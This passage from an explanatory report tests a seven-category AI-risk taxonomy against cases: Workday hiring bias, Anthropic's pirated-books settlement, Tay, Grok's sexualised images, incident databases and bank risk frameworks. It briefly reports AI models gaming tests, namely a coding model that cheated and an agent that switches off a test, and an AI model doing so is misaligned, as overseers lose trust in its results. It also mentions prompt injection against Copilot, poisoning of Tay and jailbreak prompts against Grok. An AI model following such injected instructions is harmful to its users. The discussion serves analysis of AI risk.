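| Passed in group A | Passed in group B | Ratio | How often chance alone gives a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.60 | less than 1 time in 1,000 |
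| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | about 1 time in 2 |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.83 | practically never |

The second employer fails the guideline because of a difference that means almost nothing. The third passes, although its tool clearly favours group A and about a thousand people in group B have lost an interview as a result. The guideline allows for both problems by having agencies consider statistical significance as well, so a ratio above 0.80 does not guarantee safety.

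Combining results from different jobs can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose that a tool passes 30 of 100 older applicants and 60 of 100 younger ones for an office job, and the reverse for a warehouse job. The two groups' overall pass rates are equal, a ratio of 1.0, but an older applicant for the office job is half as likely to pass as a younger one. Sellers cites Stanford research showing that hiring tools can pass an overall audit and still systematically screen out some groups. In Mobley's case, Workday says the decisions can only be judged job by job, while the plaintiffs want to combine them. Lin's 2025 order accepted that plaintiffs may prove a common policy's net effect even if some employers show no difference.

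The guideline covers race, sex and ethnic group but not age or disability, so it is only an analogy for the claim that has advanced furthest against Workday. A single ratio makes little sense for disability anyway, because the group includes people with very different conditions and many applicants do not disclose theirs. Disability law also forbids tests that tend to screen out a disabled person, which that person can show without group statistics.

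The plaintiffs may not have the data to support their age claim. Workday says that their expert did not analyse age because the data it handed over contains no ages, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation. Lin had suggested using graduation years as a substitute. If a company never records age, it can truthfully say that its hiring model does not use age, but neither the company nor anyone else can easily check whether the model disadvantages older people.

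### How an accurate model can break the law

Suppose the tool with the ratio of 0.60 predicts whether an applicant will stay for two years and is right 85 percent of the time. A court might well accept that the employer needs people who stay. But suppose another test is just as accurate and passes 55 of 100 applicants in the first group and 48 of 100 in the second, a ratio of 0.87. If the employer knows about that test and refuses to use it, the applicants can still win.

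Accuracy also depends on what the model predicts. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on customers' existing employees, which Workday disputes. If a company's managers had favoured younger people, a model that predicted their hiring choices more accurately would reproduce that preference more closely. An employer that gave a model each applicant's race would break the law even if this improved its predictions, because business necessity does not excuse deliberate discrimination.

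A useless model can still be legal. Software that chose applicants by lottery would predict nothing, but it would give every group the same chance.

### The books used to train Claude

Anthropic has agreed to pay for copying books. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and had also bought and scanned printed books.

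In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on whether this was fair use, which in American copyright law permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, because the model used them to learn to produce something different. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the result as allowing companies to train on books they purchased legally but not on illegal copies.

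The parties settled in August 2025, before a trial over the pirated copies. Alsup has since retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 listed works, or about $3,000 each before costs (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works.

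Anthropic had good reason to settle. The law allowed damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or about $72 billion for the whole list. At the usual minimum of $750 per work, the total would have been about $362 million. The authors also had reason to settle, since they could have lost at trial and received nothing. Buying the listed works at an assumed $30 a copy would have cost Anthropic about $14.5 million, roughly 1 percent of the settlement, plus the cost of scanning.

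The owners have given up claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, but not over anything Claude writes or anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that law firms filed two appeals in August over the lawyers' fees. At the end of the month an author filed a third appeal, partly because the settlement excludes books without registered copyrights. That appeal could delay payments. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have brought their own lawsuits.

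This case is a purer example of illegality than Workday's, because the fault has nothing to do with how the model behaves. Two developers could train on the same novels with the same program and settings, one using books it had bought and scanned, the other using identical text downloaded from a pirate library. The two models could have exactly the same parameters and give the same answers. An investigator couldn't find out which developer owed the authors money by testing the models, and would have to look at receipts and download records.

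### The same model under different laws

Alsup's ruling on training still stands after the settlement, but it does not bind other courts, as Silicon Canals notes. The settlement also cannot resolve his disagreement with Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that training on books without permission would often be illegal, because the resulting model could flood the market with competing works.

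European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. On November 4, 2025, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its parameters do not store them. A week later, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The facts differed from those in the London case because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The Munich court held that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model itself. A company offering the same model in both countries could not assume that winning in London would protect it in Munich.

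American employment law also varies by region. Lin ruled in March 2026 that job applicants can use the age discrimination law to challenge disparate impact. As Workday pointed out, two federal appeals courts covering six states, including Illinois and Florida, have held that they can't. A 55-year-old could therefore have a claim in San Francisco but not in Chicago over the same low score from the same software.

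Workday also argued that California's law does not protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Lin called this claim "odd" at a June hearing because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world. She later ruled that Workday could face California claims because it allegedly ran the screening from its headquarters there. Connecticut has gone further than most states. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that, since October 1, 2026, employers there may not use AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

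An AI system's legal risk depends as much on when it is used as on where. In April 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that Workday could be liable. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Workday then faced less risk of federal enforcement, although its software was no more or less fair than before.

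The order did not make disparate impact legal, because Congress wrote the rule against it into the main employment discrimination law in 1991 and a president can't repeal a statute. Private citizens and states can still sue. About three weeks after the order, Lin let the age claim proceed as a group action. If an employer stopped checking its pass rates because of the order, an applicant it rejects next year could bring a lawsuit that outlasts the administration.

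### A legal status or a way of failing?

These cases suggest that illegality does not belong on Gibian's list in the same way as fragility or incorrect learning. Those problems occur within a system and explain why it performs badly, whereas illegality depends on how a particular law, at a particular time, treats what someone did with the system. In Anthropic's case, an engineer would find no fault in the system. An engineer with full access to Workday's models could measure their pass rates, but could not learn from them whether the employer had a better alternative or which appeals court's rule applied.

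Theft and misuse, like illegality, depend on facts outside the model, such as whether the owner gave permission, but a new law does not change those facts. An organisation can also learn something about the remedy from the other categories. A fragile model needs a fallback, and a badly trained one needs a better training objective. The owner of an illegal system knows little about the remedy until a lawyer explains which law the system breaks. The remedy might be to retrain the model, buy a licence, or stop selling the system in one country.

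The category is still worth keeping for practical reasons, because the usual technical tests would have missed both problems. Testing Claude for accuracy, resistance to attack and performance under new conditions would not have revealed where the books came from. Finding such problems requires other work, such as tracing the source of each data set, comparing pass rates by group and searching for less harmful alternatives. It also requires legal expertise, because an engineer who computes a ratio of 0.60 can't say whether a court would accept the employer's reason for it.

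The penalties also differ, because a regulator can take away a model that works. In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it had accused of misleading customers about face recognition and keeping photos after people closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had developed from them. A developer can fix many technical faults by retraining, but it may be unable to retrain if it loses the right to its data.

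Anyone who keeps illegality on the list should therefore check for it on a different schedule from the other six problems. Most organisations review a model when they change it or when its performance drops. They also need a legal review when the law changes or when people start using the model in a new place. An employer that switched on Candidate Skills Match in California in 2024 and later used it to hire in Connecticut would have had two reasons for a legal review by October 2026, even if Workday had never updated the software.

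## What the seven cases share, and events that fit several categories

The table compares one documented case from each of the seven categories.

| Case | Adversary? | Behaved as trained? | Who suffered? | Who could have prevented it? | Measure of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot email flaw (hackability) | Yes, though the only known attackers were researchers | Yes, it followed instructions | No known victims | Microsoft | Share of attacks that succeed in a given number of attempts |
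| Waymo in the blackout (fragility) | No | Mostly | Other road users and people waiting for emergency crews | Waymo | Error rate under rare conditions |
| Epic's first sepsis alarm (poor development) | No | Yes, it found sepsis that doctors already suspected | Hospital staff, and possibly patients | Epic and the hospitals | AUC before treatment begins |
| Anthropic's cheating coding model (incorrect learning) | No | Yes, it passed the tests | Nobody, since it was an experiment | The writers of the training tasks | Share of runs with cheating |
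| Espionage with Claude (misuse) | Yes | Mostly | The organisations the spies broke into | The spies and, in part, Anthropic | Uplift over the best alternative |
| Copying of Claude (theft) | Yes | Yes | Anthropic | The copiers and, in part, Anthropic | Queries needed for a useful copy |
| Anthropic's pirated books (illegality) | No | Yes | Authors and publishers | Anthropic | Damages per work |

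In most of these cases, nobody programmed the behaviour that caused the problem. No programmer wrote a rule making Copilot follow strangers' instructions or chose the weights in Epic's model. Waymo is a partial exception, because its engineers designed the remote checks that produced the backlog. The pirated books case doesn't fit the pattern at all, because the authors' claim wasn't about how Claude behaves.

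The harm also depended on the setting. Copilot's tendency to follow instructions is useful, but it becomes dangerous when Copilot reads mail from strangers. One Waymo car waiting for advice is a minor nuisance, but many waiting at once are a bigger problem. The spies used skills that honest companies pay security testers for. A developer who tests only the model, without the mailbox or fleet it will work with, will miss much of the danger.

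The third column hardly separates working systems from broken ones. Epic's alarm and the coding model were both trained successfully, but for something other than what people needed, so a good training result was poor evidence that the system was safe to use.

Whether there is an adversary separates the cases more clearly. Waymo can't change how often power cuts happen, but an attacker who fails can try again or move to another company's model. The cases also differ in who is harmed. Anthropic loses money when competitors copy Claude, so it has a strong reason of its own to stop them. Delayed ambulances and missed infections mostly harm patients rather than Waymo or Epic, so pressure from regulators and customers matters more in those cases.

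### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with the public on Twitter, in March 2016 and took it offline within a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Gibian treats the episode as data poisoning, as does *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), in which researchers at Microsoft and Harvard list 11 intentional and six unintentional kinds of failure. They explain that Tay trained on some of its past conversations, so hostile users could taint later ones.

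Tay therefore meets the definition of hackability. But the attack is hard to distinguish from misuse, because the attackers needed only Twitter accounts and, as Siva Kumar and colleagues note, sent messages just as any authorised user would. Users also discovered that they could tell Tay to repeat whatever they wrote. Those posts required no learning, so they were misuse of a feature that worked as intended.

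Tay is arguably a case of poor development too. Microsoft apologised and said that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. That is a partial defence, but abuse by strangers was an obvious danger for a bot that learned from them in public. Tay would also fit the 2019 list's entry for incomplete testing, which means failing to test a system under realistic operating conditions. However, that entry comes under unintentional failures, and Tay appears in the list only as an example of poisoning.

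Incorrect learning fits because Tay's training apparently worked as designed and made it talk more like its users. Keeping saboteurs out would not have fully solved this, because well-meaning users can also teach a chatbot bad habits, as ChatGPT's users did with their ratings in 2025.

The working definition of fragility excludes Tay because there was an adversary, so the exclusion depends entirely on the users' motives. If teenagers had sent the same messages as crude jokes, with no wish to sabotage Tay, the effect on the model would have been the same, but the failure could have counted as fragility. Theft doesn't apply, since nobody copied Tay. Illegality depends on the country, because some European states ban the kind of post Tay made and the United States generally does not.

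The labels matter because they suggest different repairs. Microsoft could have prevented the poisoning by stopping Tay from learning from live conversations, but users could still have made the bot repeat slurs. Removing the repeat function would not have prevented the poisoning. A team that blamed only "data poisoning" might have stopped the learning and left the repeat function in place.

Poisoning is easier to isolate in a laboratory experiment. Siva Kumar and colleagues also cite an experiment on a model that sets doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Researchers made 8 percent of the training data malicious, which changed the dose by about 75 percent for half the patients. The researchers controlled the attack, so they knew what had caused the change. Tay's offensive posts had several causes acting at once, and it isn't clear how many posts came from each.

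### Grok's images of real people

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence), has a public account on his social network, X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. Requests rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. In the nine days from then on, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

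Conger and colleagues, writing in The New York Times, estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. They used AI models to examine 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, judged 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised. That share of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days is about three million, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports.

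The nonprofit's sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. With only 101 cases, chance alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000. For the larger total of three million images, the definition probably matters more than chance. The nonprofit counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include Musk's own bikini picture, and the total doesn't measure how many people had objected or would have. Still, if only one in 20 of those images showed a real person who had not consented, Grok would have made 150,000 of them in 11 days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

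X limited image creation to paying users on January 8. About a week later it said nobody could use Grok's X account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits also did not cover Grok's own app or website. In June the magazine Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on the site, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In its stock market filing, SpaceX, which now owns the business, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

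Governments acted quickly at first. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and French police searched X's Paris office in February as part of a wider investigation that included the images, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). In May the Paris prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, X and xAI under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

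Decisions have taken longer. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) in January. By mid-October it had narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, but it was still gathering evidence and had made no finding on the images. The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved on December 3, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) called it a test of whether Europe will enforce its existing rules. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection law on November 23, and Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation.

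### Classifying the Grok case

The company describes the event as misuse. It blames "bad actors" and says it promptly tightened its protections, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (Clubic, 2026) reports that in July the company sued a user whom it accused of evading Grok's safeguards to make illegal images. The misuse label is correct but incomplete, since people asked for humiliating pictures of others and the system made them.

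The case also fits poor development, and the evidence is strong. Virginia alleges that most major developers had built their products to refuse such requests. A tester could have uploaded a photograph of a consenting colleague and checked in a minute whether Grok refused them too. Vergnolle cites internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. X's three annual risk reports under European law did not mention Grok.

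But poor development means avoidable mistakes, and Virginia says this was no mistake. In its lawsuit, the state cites a "spicy mode" for producing nudity and published instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent", and argues that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". If a court agrees, the event shows a gap in Gibian's list. He wrote for organisations that want their systems to behave well, and none of his categories covers a builder who knowingly accepts the harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) has such a category, "harm by design", which includes apps made for undressing people. Grok would be a less clear example because it is a general-purpose chatbot.

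Hacking became relevant only after the restrictions. In the first days, users made plain requests and had no limits to get around. Once Grok began to refuse, users traded prompts for getting past its limits, which are attacks on the system. The best label for the same picture therefore changed within a few weeks.

At least some of the images were probably illegal, since many countries ban sexual images of children and a growing number ban intimate deepfakes of adults. It is less certain who broke the law. Users who requested such images may have committed crimes, while the companies' liability depends on duties that differ by country. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools began to apply only in the first week of December 2026, almost a year after the flood of images.

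The other three categories, fragility, incorrect learning and theft, fit poorly. Grok did not become fragile when demand rose fourteenfold, and it would have done less harm if it had broken down. No public evidence suggests that it had learned a goal its developers did not intend. Nobody copied Grok, and the working definition of theft covers only the model, so it excludes users taking other people's photographs without permission.

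### Counts with one label per incident

A database that allows one label per event has to discard most of this. The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit collection of public reports of harm or near misses involving AI. It held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, and as stored in July 2026 it had coded 988 incidents with categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. Some of the counts are:

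| Question | Label | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| | Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| | Other | 12 | 1% |
| Timing | After deployment | 958 | 97% |
| Type of risk | Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| | Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | 26% |
| | Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |

By these definitions, a coder could classify the Grok images as misuse, which includes making "humiliating or sexual imagery", or as exposure to toxic content, which belongs to a different part of the scheme. Choosing the second would leave the event out of the misuse count.

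A program assigned the labels automatically, and some are hard to interpret. In the database, 416 incidents are labelled intentional, but only 281 are labelled as caused mainly by a human. So at least 135 of the intentional incidents have a different main cause, nearly always the AI. The definition of intent allows this, for example when someone programs an AI to deceive, but it means 416 is not a count of attacks or malicious users.

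The 97 percent figure describes only when the risk appeared, which is often long after someone could have prevented it. Epic, for example, chose its faulty training labels before any hospital switched on the alarm. Failures before release also rarely become public.

Thefts and quiet failures are probably missing because they go unreported. A bank that replaces a bad loan model has no reason to announce it, and a company may never learn that someone copied its model. The database relies on journalism, as Hoffmann points out, so it overrepresents events that attract attention. The mix of incidents can vary greatly with the source of the reports. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses a collection of 6,639 incidents, including 6,297 from public lists of software vulnerabilities. About 95 percent of that collection concerns security, compared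 with 8 percent for privacy and security in the AI Incident Database. Neither figure is a good estimate of how much AI harm comes from security flaws.

Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents from the same database and allowed more than one cause for each. AI failures contributed to 89 of them. In another 48, nearly a quarter of the sample, public information did not show whether a user had misused an ordinary model or someone had built a model to do harm. No one could have settled those cases without knowing which system was involved.

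### How well coders agree

Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 80 of 100 incidents and chance would produce 40 agreements, κ is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

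Three studies compared people with language models on classification tasks. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), raters judged whether incidents matched a question about injuries from self-driving vehicles or one about chatbots. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorted organisations' responses to incidents. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers tagged five AI security incidents, and the team then tried ChatGPT on the same kind of task.

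| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement between a model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving injuries | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Responses to incidents | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Security incidents | 0.71 | about 0.55 |

The first three rows are kappa values and the last is an agreement index, so they are only roughly comparable. The models have plausibly improved since 2024, but the samples are small. The self-driving comparison had three human raters, and the researchers call their test a sanity check. On the chatbot question, one person agreed perfectly with the model, possibly because that person had seen the model's labels.

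An average agreement score can hide a category that coders barely agree on. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, agreement between the two coders fell to 0.17 for protections against conflicts of interest. With Gibian's list, coders would probably agree on theft much more often than on whether a fault was poor development or incorrect learning, because that distinction depends on what a competent team should have foreseen. None of these studies used his seven categories, so this is a guess.

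*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement on 20 incidents between its author and an engineer with a disclosed connection to the work. Even with independent coders, 20 agreements out of 20 would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about one in seven. Agreement on a single label can also hide overlap between classes. When a model invented legal advice or citations, the incident fitted one class by its mechanism and another by its consequence. Both coders happened to choose the consequence, so their labels matched but left out the mechanism.

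### Several labels for one event

The seven categories work better as labels that can be combined, because an investigator who has to choose only one will tend to choose only one repair. Tay fits four categories (hackability, misuse, poor development and incorrect learning). Grok probably fits four as well, with illegality in place of incorrect learning. Even the main cases fit their categories less neatly than the opening table suggests. Poor planning contributed to Waymo's blackout problems, and the copiers in the Anthropic case allegedly used stolen credit cards.

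Giving an event several labels makes the counts harder to use. Tay and Grok are two events with eight labels between them, and misuse, poor development and hackability each apply to 100 percent of them. A pie chart can't show these shares because they add up to more than 100 percent. A rise in one category may also mean only that coders have started applying more labels to each event. An organisation that needs totals can count events separately from labels, or also use a fixed rule to record one main cause for each event.

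Coders may pick only one category even when they are allowed to pick several. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) studied people rating harmful conversations, where several categories could apply. Some raters treated the task as a choice of one and filed a conversation under "financial harm" without considering whether it was also a non-violent crime. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each category would make this mistake less likely.

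The more serious problem is that responsibility can become unclear. If an event is misuse, poor development and illegality all at once, the company can blame its users, the users can blame the company for advertising a spicy mode, and a regulator can wait for a court to rule. One remedy is to record beside each label who could have acted and how. For Grok, the record would list the users who made the requests beside misuse, and xAI, which could have tested for those requests and blocked them, beside poor development. It would also list X, which published the results. Such a record can reveal gaps in oversight too. xAI is the company best placed to change the model, but MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* reports that Ofcom's investigation into Grok's output covers X but not xAI, because of the scope of the British law.

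## How existing risk frameworks divide the same ground

In the last chapter of his book, Gibian recommends that organisations extend model risk management, the practice by which banks check, approve and monitor the quantitative models they rely on, rather than create a separate process for each of his seven risks. The practice became more important after the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had valued mortgage investments with models that fitted past data well but made no allowance for a nationwide fall in house prices. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the danger of models that are "incorrect or misused".

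According to Gibian, banks then struggled to apply the practice to AI. At one large financial company, approving an AI model took four to six months on average. The model risk team, mostly lawyers and financial analysts, sent the developers lists of inputs to try, and weeks later asked why the model had answered as it did. The team dreaded having to tell a regulator that "the machine told us to do it". An insurer told Gibian that a state regulator had asked for its model's outputs for about 50,000 addresses, and that it had responded with some 20,000 printed pages.

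Gibian blames these delays on AI being "nondeterministic", so that nobody can know in advance what output an input will produce, but many of the models banks use are deterministic. The loan model gives the same answer every time it receives the same application. It is hard to review because there are so many possible applications. If a model has 20 inputs and each can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and a reviewer can learn little about the rest from 50,000 examples. A program with written rules can have as many possible inputs, but a reviewer can read the rules instead of relying on examples.

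### Gibian's three-part process

Gibian's version of model risk management has three parts: quality, security and compliance. Staff from the legal, risk and development teams review the model at each stage instead of waiting until it is finished.

Quality covers whether the model suits its task, performs well on real data and passes stress tests. It also includes traceability, a record of who made each decision about the model and why. Gibian compares this to the notes CIA officers keep so a colleague can take over at any moment. Security covers attacks and theft. Compliance covers the law and ethics, including whether someone could abuse the system. How strict the checks are depends on the use. For example, the US Air Force uses AI both to predict when aircraft need maintenance and to aim weapons, and Gibian would set different thresholds for the two.

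Six of the seven categories each fit into one part of Gibian's framework. Poor development and incorrect learning belong to quality, hackability and theft to security, and misuse and illegality to compliance. Fragility falls under two parts, because Gibian puts stress tests under quality and drift under security.

Drift can happen without an attacker, as it did in the loan model when interest rates rose. Gibian links drift to security because it can open security gaps and because attackers can also degrade a model over time by feeding it bad data. The same monitoring might detect both. But the people who see which borrowers are falling behind are best placed to notice that a loan model has drifted, and they seldom work in security. To save effort, Gibian suggests labelling new data only when the inputs start to look unusual. He concedes that this can miss some changes, and it would have missed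 the rise in defaults among the bank's high-debt borrowers.

Gibian wants the chief information security officer, the executive who protects a company's computers and data, to run the security part, and in one passage he puts this officer in charge of the whole process. He argues that no other department in a big company is well suited to handle cyber, physical and algorithmic risks together. That is a good reason for the officer to lead on hackability and theft. But the officer may know little about whether a hiring tool has an unlawful disparate impact, or whether a hospital has labelled its sepsis cases correctly.

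### What happened to the bank guidance

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance that Gibian had built on. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to consider how complex a model is, how good its data are, how much business depends on it and what it is for. It also advises that independent experts challenge the model throughout its life, examining its design, comparing its outputs with real outcomes and monitoring whether it still works as conditions change.

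This covers poor development and fragility well. It also covers some incorrect learning, because a bank that compared predictions with repayment over the whole loan would find that its model had learned to predict only the first year. On misuse, it warns explicitly that even a sound, accurate model can be high-risk if it is "misapplied or misused", as when the personnel department borrowed the loan model to screen job applicants.

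The guidance does not mention attackers or theft, and it hardly deals with illegality. A footnote says regulators may still act if poor model risk management leads to violations of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which accompanied the guidance, withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models that had an appendix partly about compliance. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so harm to a wrongly rejected borrower does not clearly count unless it costs someone money.

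The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it.

The guidance covers the loan model and other machine-learning models that neither generate content nor act as agents. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover an assistant like Copilot. In April the three agencies said they planned to request information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

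In November the OCC addressed part of the gap with guidance for its own examiners. The announcement's title, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), is misleading because the OCC, following an executive order, now uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, not just the smarter-than-human machines that Gibian left out of his list.

In the framework itself, the OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it mostly changes risks that banks already manage, such as credit, compliance and operational risk. The framework has 16 components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Model risk management is only one of them, alongside others such as cybersecurity, privacy and compliance. The framework is therefore closer to Gibian's proposal than the April guidance is.

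Examiners may judge an AI system by what it could do if it failed, rather than by how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists other considerations that would have been relevant to the cases above. A bank may count every tool an agent can use as a possible route for attack, as Copilot's access to files was. It may also monitor for rare events that cause serious harm as well as for average performance, which would help with failures like Waymo's. The law firm notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

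A bank's AI systems therefore come under different documents. The framework for a customer service chatbot includes cyberattacks. The main document for the loan model is the April guidance, which omits them. General cybersecurity rules still apply to the loan model, but they focus on protecting computers and data, and a dishonest broker could fool the model just by submitting applications, without breaking into anything.

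### Sorting failures by intent

The 2019 list by Siva Kumar and colleagues divides failures into intentional ones, in which an attacker tries to subvert the system, and unintentional ones, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". According to the list, seven of the 11 attacks require no access beyond what the owner has authorised. For example, an attacker can fool a classifier or copy a model by sending queries, as any customer might.

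Passwords and firewalls are therefore a weak defence against these attacks, and the law may be too. Gibian writes that American anti-hacking law does not cover someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, because that person never gains access to the car's computer.

The 2019 list covers hackability in most detail and has an entry for model stealing. Its entries for distribution shift and for tilted or noisy images cover fragility, and its entry for reward hacking covers incorrect learning. Poor development has one entry, incomplete testing, so Epic's choice of labels has no obvious place. Illegality is not on the list, although the researchers discuss how existing laws might apply to each attack. The list also has no entry for a user who asks a chatbot for help with a crime. The nearest entry to misuse is "reprogramming", which means making a model do a job it was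 not built for. In one experiment, researchers made an image classifier count squares. They suggested that an attacker could use a photo service in the same way to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

Microsoft used the list to change how it develops software. Its engineers must consider likely attacks before they release a machine-learning system, and its incident teams have a standard way to classify flaws. A list of attacks suits this purpose because engineers can test for each one.

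A later framework from the network equipment company Cisco tries to combine security and safety. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 goals an attacker might have, 40 techniques for achieving them and 112 variations. It also lists 25 categories of harmful content, because attackers often target security and safety together. For example, someone might use prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal training data at the same time.

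The framework is less complete than its title suggests. Chang and colleagues define safety broadly enough to include reliability, but the safety part of their classification covers only content. A robotaxi that stops at a dark traffic signal involves no attacker and no offensive text, so it is hard to classify. They also compare the framework with four alternatives on seven points, giving their own full marks on all seven and each of the others full marks on at most one. Cisco sells AI security products, so the comparison is of limited value.

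Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* looks at intent in the AI system as well as in people. It concerns much more capable systems than those Gibian wrote about, and it distinguishes four sources of risk:

- Misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm.
- Misalignment, in which the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.
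- Mistakes, in which the system causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks, which come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, so that changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

This division splits incorrect learning according to what the system knows. The X-ray network that used the hospital as a clue made mistakes, because it did not know what its developers wanted. A coding agent that understands the task and switches off the test anyway is misaligned. The distinction is useful because better information may correct a mistake but will not stop a system that already knows it is doing the wrong thing. But it is hard to apply, because developers can observe what a system does far more easily than what it knows.

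Fragility and poor development both fall under the category of mistakes, and theft matters mainly because a thief could misuse the model. Illegality has no category of its own. Prompt injection is hard to categorize because a stranger gives the harmful instruction and the person using Copilot is the victim.

### Separating causes from effects

A list based on intent reveals little about who gets hurt or how. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which supplied the labels for the AI Incident Database, records this separately. Its first version, in 2024, collected 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks, and organising them required two classifications.

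One taxonomy classifies risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after release. The other sorts risks into seven domains, such as discrimination, misinformation, and privacy and security. Each of the three causal factors also has an "other" option, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible causes, and 27 × 7 = 189 combinations of cause and domain. For example, if a company discriminated against older applicants, the domain would be the same whether it did so on purpose or by accident, but the cause would differ.

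Gibian's list combines the two kinds of question, which helps explain why so many events fit several of his categories. A single event can have one category as its cause, such as poor development, and another as its consequence, such as illegality.

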